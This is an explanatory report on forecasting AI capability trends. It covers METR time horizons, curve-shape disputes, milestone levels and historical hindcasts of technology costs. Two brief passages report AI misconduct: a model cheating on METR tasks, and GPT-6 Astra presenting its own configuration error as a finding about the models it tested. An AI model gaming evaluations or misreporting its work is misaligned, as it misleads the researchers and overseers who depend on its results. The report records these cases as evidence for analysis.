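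The measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index that Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks, and a similar index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. Steady exponential progress is a straight line on all four. Epoch compared eight curves. The slowest was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Lines with a break and several curves that bend upwards gradually fell in between. One curve used two unconnected lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, work through a problem in writing before they answer.

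Epoch fitted every curve to the first four or five data points and measured each curve's errors on the later data. It then added one more observation and repeated the process. The main score was the average error on results from the following six months. Epoch also prepared each data set in four ways, for instance by counting only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases, and checked whether removing a single observation would change which curve performed best.

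On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, progress had clearly accelerated relative to a single straight line from 2023 onwards. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Epoch doesn't attribute this to reasoning alone, because within the same few months companies also began using more computing power to run models and more reinforcement learning to train them.

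WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single line predicted it best. In this benchmark, models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and recent training has not focused on these conditions. The benchmark also has only about a year of results from before the first reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change reliably. The three measures that did accelerate consist mostly of programming and mathematics tasks whose answers can be checked, so a forecaster whose milestone depends on judgement has less reason to use the faster line.

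The result is good evidence that progress sped up, but much weaker evidence about what happens next. Several of the upward-bending curves also did well on each measure, and Epoch says it can't determine a precise growth rate. A six-month test can't do much to distinguish these curves, for the same reason that two doublings can't distinguish a fraction of 0.9 from a fraction of 1. The winning curve also benefited from hindsight, because its second line is drawn through reasoning models, and there were none before September 2024.

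### A proposed inflection point in June 2025

Some researchers saw the same burst of progress as the steep middle of an S-curve. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR had considered an S-curve in its original paper and found an inflection point far in the future. The new fit placed the inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the new paper appeared.

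The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but the errors were measured in units of time, which favors whichever curve passes closest to the newest few models. Missing a 2-hour time horizon by 10% is an error of 12 minutes. Overestimating GPT-2's 2-second horizon by a factor of ten, or more than three doublings, is an error of only 18 seconds, which adds almost nothing when squared. METR had fitted its line to the logarithms of the time horizons, where the size of an error depends on the ratio between the predicted and actual values. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it.

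They also offered a reason to expect a plateau. In their second model, a system's time horizon is its basic ability, which comes from the size of the model and its training data, multiplied by a boost from reasoning. Each factor follows its own S-curve. For a simplified version with evenly spaced inflection points, they prove that a product of S-curves can keep growing roughly exponentially as long as a new factor takes off while the old ones flatten. After the last factor passes its inflection point, fewer than two doublings remain. On this account, the straight line on METR's chart comes from a series of separate breakthroughs and will continue only as long as new ones arrive.

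In the fitted model, the inflection point was in November 2024 for basic ability and on 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The model's projection stayed close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattened. Ge and colleagues presented the projection as a plausible alternative, not a forecast, and asked others to check it against new measurements.

A simple S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR measured two models released within two months of the inflection date, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists their time horizons as 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4. The halfway level was therefore about 100 minutes, and the ceiling a little over 3 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 was above that ceiling, with a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the same set of tasks, according to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*. METR posted that result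 on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper, but the paper's list of models ends just before Claude Opus 4.5.

Opus 4.5's high estimate might have been luck, since its confidence interval was wide, but later models give stronger evidence that progress did not level off at the simple S-curve's ceiling. On METR's revised tasks, the same calculation puts that ceiling at about 5 hours. The estimates are about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 for Claude Mythos Preview, and even the lower ends of their confidence intervals are above the ceiling.

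The two-part model is harder to test, because METR's measurements became unreliable around the time reasoning was supposed to pass its inflection point. In a report of 26 June 2026, METR could not settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the possible values as about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves out the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. Growth since Mythos Preview had stalled if the lowest value is right, and accelerated sharply if the highest is. The range covers four and a half doublings, and METR considered none of the figures robust.

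METR's longer tasks have since made the plateau look unlikely. In November 2026, four months after the two projections were due to diverge, the update from Kinniment and colleagues still showed exponential growth on checkable tasks, as Newsroom America reported. That growth was faster than the 7-month trend in Ge and colleagues' comparison. The record on the ECI was also still rising. A few months is too short a period to rule out a later inflection point. Ge and colleagues also argue more generally that continued exponential growth may require further breakthroughs, and this argument doesn't depend on the date they estimated. AI-assisted research could produce such breakthroughs, but their model doesn't include it.

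Measuring progress by task length can also bend the curve. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty rises little between 2 and 30 minutes, so a model series improving at a steady rate would move through that range quickly and then appear to slow down. Someone fitting an S-curve to hours could mistake this for a method reaching its limits. Very long tasks could have the opposite effect. If they add little difficulty per doubling, steady improvement would look superexponential, and the AI Futures Project included this possibility in its forecast.

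### The dispute over the AI 2027 curve

AI 2027 came with a forecasting model that gave about 45% weight to a superexponential curve. In the superexponential version with typical settings, an AI's 80% time horizon started at 15 minutes, the first doubling took 4.5 months, and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. The model also assumed that AI would speed up research as it improved, which made progress accelerate even in the runs labelled exponential.

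In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long criticism of this model. Titotal objected that the date when the curve reaches infinity did not depend on the starting time horizon. Even if the horizon had started at a nanosecond, the curve would have reached a trillion-year milestone before 2030. Titotal also objected that the 10% figure, which largely determines the date, had little explanation and no estimate of uncertainty.

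The AI Futures Project's original reasons for the superexponential also drew criticism. One was that companies had begun to release models sooner after finishing them, but titotal pointed out that this implies slower progress. If an old model waited seven months for release and a new one waited only one, the time between finishing the two was six months longer than the time between their releases. The Project agreed to remove the argument. The faster growth of 2024 and 2025 was also weak support, since it might have been a temporary fluctuation or the start of a faster but steady exponential.

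titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI research in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022, whereas one of the forecasters had put the effect of AI assistance at 3 to 30%. The curves did not match the historical time horizons well either.

The most general objection was that the data did little to determine which curve was right. When METR's chart had 11 points, titotal fitted two superexponential curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers. The fits were almost indistinguishable, but one curve reached infinity by 2030 while the other gave a time horizon of a few months for that year. With different assumptions about which points mattered, titotal drew six curves whose dates for a superhuman coder, an AI better than the best human programmers, ranged from 2026 to never.

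The AI Futures Project replied in detail at the end of 2025 and conceded several points. The backwards test had exposed a programming error. The model was meant to interpolate the speed-up that AI adds to research, but it interpolated the total speed instead. As a result, halfway to a superhuman coder, the model had research going 3.06 times as fast as without AI, instead of the intended 1.87. Fixing the error moved the median date nine months later. Together, the corrections prompted by titotal and a second critic, Peter Johnson, moved Eli Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 in the simpler of the Project's two models. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. With the error fixed, the superexponential curve matched past time horizons much better, though the Project attributed this partly to luck.

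The Project did not change its position on the shape itself, and said that 45% had been too little weight. Its main argument is based on the definition of a time horizon, which compares AI with people. An AI that outperformed people at every length of task would have no length at which it began to fail, so its time horizon would be infinite. If such an AI is possible with a finite amount of computing power, growth must at some point become faster than exponential. titotal had found an infinite time horizon unreasonable, since a task that takes a person a thousand years would be an enormous achievement for any system. The Project answered with a thought experiment in which human programmers run at 100 times normal speed. They could attempt a task 100 times in the period allowed, so if they could recognise a success, a 2% chance per attempt would be enough to keep them above 80% at any length.

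The other argument is that people use the same skills, such as planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes, repeatedly whether a project lasts one year or ten. An AI that had learned these skills would have little more to learn for longer tasks. titotal doubted this for language models, which learn from examples, because examples of year-long projects are scarce.

The Project also answered the nanosecond objection. It holds that how easy a doubling is depends on the AI's current ability, not on the date, so anyone who lowers the starting level should also lengthen the first doubling time. In the example with 6-month doublings, starting one doubling lower would then add 6.7 months at the beginning instead of 2.1 months at the end. The model then gives sensible results, but the fraction and the first doubling time must both be right for the same level of ability.

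No one has yet tested whether doublings get easier as tasks get longer. Lifland's intuition was that the effect would become substantial for tasks lasting weeks to months, and that the formula was too aggressive for shorter ones. Nguyen and Fithian's line is nearly straight above half an hour and shows no clear sign of doublings getting easier. But METR's longest tasks take only about 30 hours, and Lifland would not have expected much of an effect in that range.

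Early results seemed to favour titotal, but they were compared with a line that was a poor test of AI 2027's forecast. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, its 80% time horizon was 25 minutes. One reply to tdo's post noted that the superexponential line on AI 2027's published chart stood at 4 hours by the end of the year. Reaching that would have taken more than three doublings in under five months. However, titotal had discovered that the forecasting model had not produced the line, and the Project later found that a separate programming error had made it rise too steeply in 2025.

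The 2026 data support parts of both positions. In January, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, and in November it estimated about 110 days. The later estimate was no shorter, which fits the faster steady exponential that titotal had offered as an alternative, although an average over the whole period could hide a recent change and METR had also changed the tasks. But in its assessment of Anthropic, METR found the research speed-up that the AI Futures Project had built into every version of its curve, and the speed-up came earlier than in the scenario.

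## Setting the level that counts as the milestone

A fitted curve gives the date when a measurement will reach some number. People usually want the date of an event, such as an AI company no longer needing its programmers, so the forecaster has to decide which number corresponds to the event. The trend data can't determine that number. If the forecaster chooses a time horizon of 100 hours and the event actually requires 800, the forecast date is three doublings too early. That is 11 months at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, or 21 months at the older doubling time of 7 months.

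### How long a task an Automated Coder must handle

One of the AI Futures Project's milestones is the Automated Coder (AC), the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coders. This definition doesn't mention task length, but the Project first used the time horizon to forecast when AC would arrive. It has since said that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite one does. It now gives more weight to other measures, mainly how much AI speeds up coding.

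One argument for a fairly low level is that an engineer's year of work isn't a single year-long task. METR counts something as one task only if it can't easily be split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. If a company could divide all its programming into week-long pieces, a reliable 40-hour time horizon might be enough, however long the projects lasted. But someone would have to do the engineering work of dividing up the projects and making the pieces fit together.

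Other considerations raise the level. METR times people who are new to each task, while AC requires replacing people who know their company's code. Suppose an experienced engineer needs 2 hours for work that takes a newcomer 8. An AI with an 8-hour time horizon can then do only work that takes the engineer 2 hours, so the required level is four times as high and the date is two doublings later. METR's tasks are also much cleaner than ordinary work. In its original study, AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and in a follow-up they did substantially worse when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it with a program.

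Time horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, and each order of magnitude is 3.3 doublings, which take a year at the current rate. So there may be no right time horizon to set for AC. If AI coders keep failing at one essential part of the job, however long that part takes, their time horizon on everything else could reach thousands of hours and the company would still want its engineers.

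Companies also set milestones, and a loose definition makes them hard to forecast. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, meaning a system that can do clearly specified research work under human direction, including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November, put the agents' success rate without human help at 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Both statements can be true, because the definition of the intern gives no success rate and allows for human direction. A forecaster who had translated "a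 few days" into a 50% time horizon of 24 working hours would probably have judged the goal unmet.

OpenAI has also asked its staff a question close to the one that defines AC. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. AC is roughly the point where the answer for software engineers reaches 100%. The question was hypothetical, but its answers don't need to be converted from hours into a staffing decision.

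### Benchmark hours and working hours

OpenAI's success rates come from tasks its researchers gave to coding agents during their own work. In the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded, grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need, and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. In the November figures, unassisted success rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

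These rates are still far below what one would expect from METR's benchmark, on which an early version of Claude Mythos Preview already had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours in March. Naam argues that this gap makes the best-known AI forecasts wrong. He compares three benchmark-based figures with the length of real tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google. For Google, he uses the model card, the technical document published with Gemini 4 Argon.

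| Benchmark-based figure, at 80% success | Ratio to OpenAI's real work | Ratio to Google's real work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate for the same model | 33 (5.0 doublings) | 41 (5.4 doublings) |
| AI 2027 scenario | 111 (6.8 doublings) | 114 (6.8 doublings) |
| Best model on 1 September 2026 | 133 (7.1 doublings) | 177 (7.5 doublings) |

The first and last rows start from ECI scores, which Naam converts into METR time horizons. The best model's horizon is 26.7 hours, so the ratios imply real-work horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The first row is the fairest comparison because both numbers in each ratio are for the same model. The last row compares the companies' agents with the strongest model from any company, and that mismatch alone accounts for a factor of about four.

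Drawing METR's success curve through OpenAI's two published October rates gives a rough check. With the rates placed at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale, the curve gives a 50% time horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes, close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratio.

Some of the gap comes from differences in how the two sides measure time and success. METR measures how long a task would take a newcomer. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who knows the project, OpenAI would rate the same task as shorter than METR would. OpenAI's November figures also count any task that needed human help as a failure. In the six months covered by the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention, so including them more than doubled the success rate. The stricter standard is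 right for AC, where the company would have no engineers left to help, but it is too strict for judging how useful the agents are now.

Naam also lists three objections from critics, one of which is that some real tasks are impossible. For example, a researcher may ask for an experiment that can't work or an analysis of data that don't exist. METR's tasks rarely have this problem, since people have completed most of them. The objection matters most at 80% reliability, because if more than a fifth of requests are impossible, even a perfect agent can't succeed on 80% of them.

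In the October figures, the 80% time horizon would rise from 16 minutes to about 77 minutes if 30% of the requests were impossible and OpenAI excluded them. If half were impossible, excluding them would raise it to about 4.5 hours. The benchmark-based estimate for the same model is about 6.6 hours, so impossible requests could explain part of the gap but probably not all of it.

Converting the software engineering index into hours, instead of the general ECI, would hardly change a gap of five doublings. The ECI might be the wrong index to convert because it combines software engineering with mathematics and other skills. But Lee found that GPT-6 Astra scored two points lower in software engineering than overall, which is less than two months of progress at the rate Epoch measured in September, or about half a doubling.

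The conversion itself is a more serious problem. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay from August 2026, compares the ECI to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. The spacing comes from the statistical model's assumptions. The essay also warns that the ECI and the time horizon may share distortions, because developers build models and benchmarks in response to each other. Agreement between the two measures would then be weak evidence that either is right. If this is correct, both Naam's exact ratios and forecasts that use the ECI to extend METR's chart are unreliable.

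The remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies in the comparison. Naam had little data from Anthropic and criticises the company for publishing less than OpenAI. Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. But The Rundown AI points out that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, a measure that can't be compared with OpenAI's success rate. METR saw much more of Anthropic's internal evidence, but its published report is heavily redacted because, Anthropic said, the details could help other developers.

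The two companies' best models had similar scores on public benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by three points in software engineering, which is less than three months of progress and less than one doubling. Anthropic could still be five doublings ahead in real work, but if such a large lead hardly showed up on benchmarks, that would strengthen Naam's case that they are a poor guide to real work.

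### Constant and widening gaps

How the gap affects a forecast depends on whether it is growing. If the time horizon on benchmarks is always 33 times the one in real work, the forecaster can multiply the milestone level by 33 and keep the same trend. The forecast date then moves later by five doublings, however far away the milestone was. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, the delay is 18 months.

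If the gap is widening, raising the level won't fix the forecast, because real-work ability is growing more slowly than the benchmark trend. The error is larger for more distant milestones, so the forecaster needs a separate growth rate for real work.

Naam argues that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's real-work time horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than either AI 2027 or an extension of METR's chart implied. Fitting the same curve to OpenAI's March figures as to its October ones gives a similar result at 80% but a very different one at 50%.

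| Success rate | March | October | Implied doubling time | Time from October to 160 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months | 2.6 years |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months | 14 years |

At 50% success, progress on real work is not much slower than METR's 3.6-month doubling time. It fell only about half a doubling further behind in seven months, compared with about 1.6 doublings at 80% success. A forecaster could therefore use the same four success rates to support a date in 2029 or one around 2040, depending on the level chosen.

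The 80% row is much less trustworthy. Its time horizons are around a quarter of an hour, but they are estimated from tasks that take at least two hours, so the estimates depend heavily on the slope of the fitted curve. If agents had succeeded on 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the curve would have been steeper and the 80% time horizon would have been 28 minutes. Worse performance would therefore have shortened the implied doubling time from 19 months to 6. The 50% time horizon would have changed by only a few minutes. Success rates on shorter tasks would give a better estimate of the 80% time horizon, but results from the two longer ranges aren't enough to show that progress at high reliability is slow.

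OpenAI also reports that its researchers gradually gave agents longer and higher-level work, which would make progress look slower than it was. But the researchers may also have learned which tasks to delegate, which would make progress look faster. OpenAI says that better models and better delegation could both explain the improvement. Giving each new generation of models the same set of real tasks would separate these effects.

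### Work that a program can't score

Even an accurate average for real work wouldn't be enough to set the level for AC, because the company would still need people for whatever its AI coders do badly. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. On the October curve, task length would have to double more than five times for success to fall from 79% to 25%, so the type of task can matter as much as a thirtyfold or fortyfold difference in length.

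OpenAI's researchers also criticised the agents' judgement. In interviews, they credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, though they said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. People still mostly chose what to work on. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of research work, high-level planning made up very little of it.

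METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations in the update by Kinniment and colleagues useful, but the models' work had improved. According to Newsroom America, METR rated newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for the models of a year earlier. A design can apparently reach METR's bar even if its researchers wouldn't use it.

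These ratings show the direction of change but not its rate. Nobody knows how many more steps of that size separate "borderline above the bar" from an evaluation that METR would adopt, or whether the steps are equal. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. A forecaster whose milestone depends on such tasks may have a clear trend for one skill and only a few verbal grades for another that matters just as much.

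In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six leading models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. They marked the results against the same requirements they would use for a human employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task to a model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

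Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't put AI 65% of the way to automating the work, because the models may be meeting the easier requirements first. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was testing, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. An error like this can make a whole piece of work worthless even if most of the requirements are met, and a person has to find the error.

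Hong reports that when Epoch repeated the test in November, all six models fell short of the standard for an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores. So a record ECI score didn't mean a model could replace Epoch's staff, even on selected tasks.

Epoch's average score is also a flawed trend to extrapolate. The researchers removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If they keep removing tasks that AI has mastered, the average could stay around 65% while AI takes over more of the job. Counting the tasks that Epoch has handed over to AI would track the milestone better.

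### Reasoning from the difficulty of the task

A skill that AI lacks entirely has no trend to extrapolate, because a straight line through two years of zero success stays at zero. Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. For tasks it can't do, or does very badly, he would instead estimate how difficult the task is and what resources it would take to automate it.

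He argues partly from history. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne expected computers to do well at tasks for which a programmer could write rules covering every situation. Over the next decade, deep learning produced systems that do many tasks without anyone understanding their internal computations. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do. It did not include answering questions, programming or mathematics, so someone who extended each trend in the table to 2025 would have missed the abilities that mattered most.

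Erdil makes the same criticism of an economic forecast by Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.7% to output over ten years. Acemoglu multiplies the share of tasks that language models could affect (20%) by the share of those that would be worth automating (23%), then applies a cost saving of about 15%. Erdil considers this reasonable if AI remains a better version of current language models, but he rejects the assumption that the share of tasks AI could affect will stay at 20% for a decade.

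His alternative starts from the human brain, which shows that a physical system can do these tasks with limited resources. He puts its computing power at about 10¹⁵ operations per second. A person has lived about a billion seconds by age 30, so a lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations. AI companies can already match both figures and, on most tasks, the amount of data a person sees, but they lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution produced one, and Erdil uses physical limits to estimate that this took fewer than 10⁴⁵ operations.

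To turn this into a probability, he assumes that the computation needed to find such an algorithm is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between what people have already used and 10⁴⁵ operations. He puts past use somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations, which leaves 15 to 19 orders of magnitude. He expects the total to grow a thousandfold by the end of the decade, covering three of them, so the chance of success by then is around 20%. He halves this to 10% in case this model is wrong. He then argues that the true figure should be significantly higher, because engineers can make up for a worse algorithm by using more computation to train and run the AI, which evolution couldn't do.

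This calculation still uses a trend, because Erdil gets the thousandfold increase by extrapolating spending on computation. The milestone is now measured in operations instead of hours. Ray Kurzweil did much the same in 1999, when he combined an estimate of the brain's computing power with Moore's law to predict human-level AI in 2029. The new milestone level is also far less certain. Its range of 15 orders of magnitude is about 50 doublings, while the widest expert range for the time horizon at which AI would match human coders was eight doublings. The 10% figure depends heavily on spreading the probability evenly over that range, which Erdil offers as a conservative way to handle ignorance.

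His argument is more useful for predicting which tasks AI will master first. He expects AI to reach human level earliest where it has the most data and where evolution has given people the least specialised ability. So he expects scientific reasoning to reach that level before perception and movement, although many people would guess the reverse. The large set of mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026 fits this prediction. But mathematics is also unusually easy to check, so the results fit equally well with the view that AI improves fastest where companies can score its answers automatically. The two explanations lead to different predictions for tasks that need research judgement, such as designing a good evaluation. If progress depends on easy checking, AI should keep improving slowly at these tasks, and AC could arrive long after the time horizon on checkable tasks has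 passed any level a forecaster might choose.

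## How far past technology trends strayed from their forecasts

AI capability trends are too recent to show how far forecasts based on them are likely to miss. Older technologies have records long enough for hindcasts, in which researchers make a forecast using only the data available in some past year and compare it with what happened.

### Testing forecasts on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond assembled yearly costs for 66 technologies, mostly from a database that researchers at the Santa Fe Institute had compiled from published studies. The technologies include transistors, DNA sequencing, solar modules, beer and milk, but well over half are industrial chemicals. Many of the series are only 15 or 20 years long.

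For each year in each cost series, "How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" averaged the previous five yearly changes and projected that trend forward from that year's cost. This gave 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, to compare with actual costs. Five changes is very little data for fitting a trend. The paper used such a short window to allow the largest number of tests, but the forecasts improved with longer windows of up to 16 changes.

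A 10% error is large for milk, whose cost hardly fluctuates, and small for computer memory. Dividing each error by the size of the random yearly fluctuations in the data used for the forecast puts the technologies on the same scale.

The sample is biased in favor of trend forecasting because Farmer and Lafond kept only the 53 technologies with a statistically significant improvement over the whole series. They dropped 13 others, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. A forecaster in the past couldn't have known which technologies would pass that test. The results barely changed when Farmer and Lafond removed half of the 53 at random, but this doesn't show what the results would have been with the 13 others included.

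### Whether a shock fades or stays

Costs never follow a trend exactly, and a forecast depends on what the forecaster assumes about the deviations. Let y be the natural logarithm of the cost and μ its average yearly change, called the drift. The two main models are:

> trend-stationary: y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t)
>
> random walk with drift: y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here e and n are random shocks. In the trend-stationary model, a shock affects only its own year, and the series then returns to its trend line. In the random walk, each year starts from the previous year's value, so a shock shifts every later value.

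Suppose a product normally gets 10% cheaper each year, but a shortage keeps its price flat for one year. The trend-stationary model predicts a fall of about 19% the next year, which would return the price to its original trend line. The random walk predicts the usual 10% fall, so its forecasts stay about 11% above that line.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used trend-stationary models, which assume that costs return to a long-run trend line, in an earlier set of hindcasts on 62 technologies. The cost of solar electricity had risen in the years before its forecast, partly because materials had become more expensive, and was above the trend line. The model therefore predicted a sharp drop in the first year. Industry experts did expect the increase to be temporary, but the model would have predicted the same drop if it had been permanent.

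Farmer and Lafond report that the random walk forecasts better on average than a line fitted to the whole past, especially over short periods. The fitted line can start far from the latest cost, and that gap is an immediate source of error.

The evidence for the random walk is reasonable but not decisive. Statistical tests for whether shocks persist have little power on series this short, and the comparison with Nagy and colleagues' study relies on similar but not identical data. Long-range forecasts don't help much to distinguish the two models either, because an error in the estimated slope makes both miss by more the further ahead they forecast.

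### How the error grows

The random walk gives a simple formula for the size of the error. If K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, and the forecaster uses m past steps to look τ steps ahead, then:

> expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from future shocks. Each step adds one independent shock, so the variances add up. This part of the error would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly.

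The τ²/m term comes from error in estimating the drift. The average of m past changes has a variance of K²/m, and its error is added at each of the τ steps in the forecast, which multiplies that variance by τ². The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many steps as the past data. In longer forecasts, error in the estimated drift contributes more variance than future shocks do.

The formula assumes that the forecaster knows K. A forecaster who estimates K from the same m steps should multiply the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3). This correction doubles the expected squared error for the five-step windows in the hindcasts but adds only 7% for a 33-step record.

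In the hindcasts, the errors grew with τ as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond attributed this to autocorrelation, meaning that a bad year tends to be followed by another. They changed the model so that part of each shock carries over into the next year:

> y(t) − y(t − 1) = μ + v(t) + θ × v(t − 1)

With θ at 0.63, a shock that raises the log cost by 1 this year raises it by another 0.63 next year, and the full 1.63 is permanent. The squared error becomes

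> K² ÷ (1 + θ²) × [−2θ + (1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)]

When the forecast horizon and the data record are both long, this is approximately the simple formula multiplied by (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²), a factor of 1.9 when θ is 0.63.

That value of θ matched the errors at nearly every distance up to 20 years, but Farmer and Lafond had chosen it to fit them. When they estimated θ from the individual series, the average was only about 0.25, which made the predicted errors somewhat too small. So the extra error is well established, but its cause is less certain. Some of the autocorrelation may come from the data, since averaging prices over a year makes consecutive changes look related. Allowing for autocorrelation in the forecasts themselves reduced the errors by a few percent at most.

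For longer-range forecasts, actual progress also tended to be slightly slower than predicted. This bias was not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead, and there was less data beyond that.

### From an error in cost to an error in the date

Dividing an error in the level by the drift gives the error in the date. Suppose a quantity improves by 0.5 log units a year, which means doubling every 17 months, with yearly noise of 0.25. These figures are close to those for transistors. A forecast four years ahead from six past changes has an expected squared error of 0.25² × (4 + 16/6), or 0.42. The typical error in the level is the square root, 0.65 log units, or nearly a factor of two. Dividing that by 0.5 gives a date error of 1.3 years.

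The corrections make a noticeable difference in this example.

| Version of the formula | Error in log units | Error in the date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known noise, independent shocks | 0.65 | 1.3 years |
| Noise estimated from the same six steps | 0.83 | 1.7 years |
| Known noise, autocorrelated shocks (θ = 0.63) | 0.82 | 1.6 years |
| Estimated noise and autocorrelated shocks | 1.06 | 2.1 years |

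These are standard errors, so about one forecast in three would miss by more. The errors are also asymmetric, which dividing by the drift doesn't show. Slow progress delays the milestone, giving errors more time to build up. Even in the simplest version, the edges of the one-standard-error band reach the milestone about 1 year early and 1.7 years late.

The technologies in the data that improved faster were also noisier, so their dates were not necessarily easier to forecast, even though a given error in the level corresponds to less time when improvement is fast. A straight line, with noise equal to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement, explained 87% of the variation in noise. The last column below applies the simple formula to a forecast four years ahead from six past changes.

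| Technology | Yearly improvement (log units) | Yearly noise (log units) | Error in the date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 0.83 | 2.6 years |
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 1.2 years |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 0.45 | 0.38 | 2.2 years |
| Solar modules | 0.10 | 0.15 | 3.9 years |

DNA sequencing improved eight times as fast as solar modules, but its date error was only a third smaller.

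A longer record helps, but forecasts can still be far off. Farmer and Lafond used 33 past changes to forecast the price of solar modules in 2030 from the 2013 price. The trend implied a fall of 1.7 log units, to less than a fifth of the starting price. With autocorrelation, the standard error was about 1 log unit, equivalent to about ten years of progress at the average rate. They therefore gave a 5% chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

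### Why Wright's law misses at the same times

A forecaster might try to improve on a time trend by using Wright's law, which ties costs to cumulative production. If a technology gets cheaper because its makers learn from experience, the forecaster should be able to use production figures to predict when progress will speed up or slow down.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested the law on 51 of the same technologies. They used the same hindcasting method, with one change to the model:

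> y(t) − y(t − 1) = ω × [x(t) − x(t − 1)] + noise

Here x is the logarithm of cumulative production, and ω measures how strongly cost responds to it. For solar modules ω is −0.38, so each doubling of cumulative production cuts the price by 23%.

Lafond and colleagues gave Wright's law a large advantage in their test by supplying the true future production figures, which a real forecaster would have to predict. Even so, Wright's law did only slightly better than the time trend, which used only past costs. In the vast majority of cases, the two forecasts missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. Wright's law was also only slightly ahead in the earlier trend-stationary hindcasts by Nagy and colleagues.

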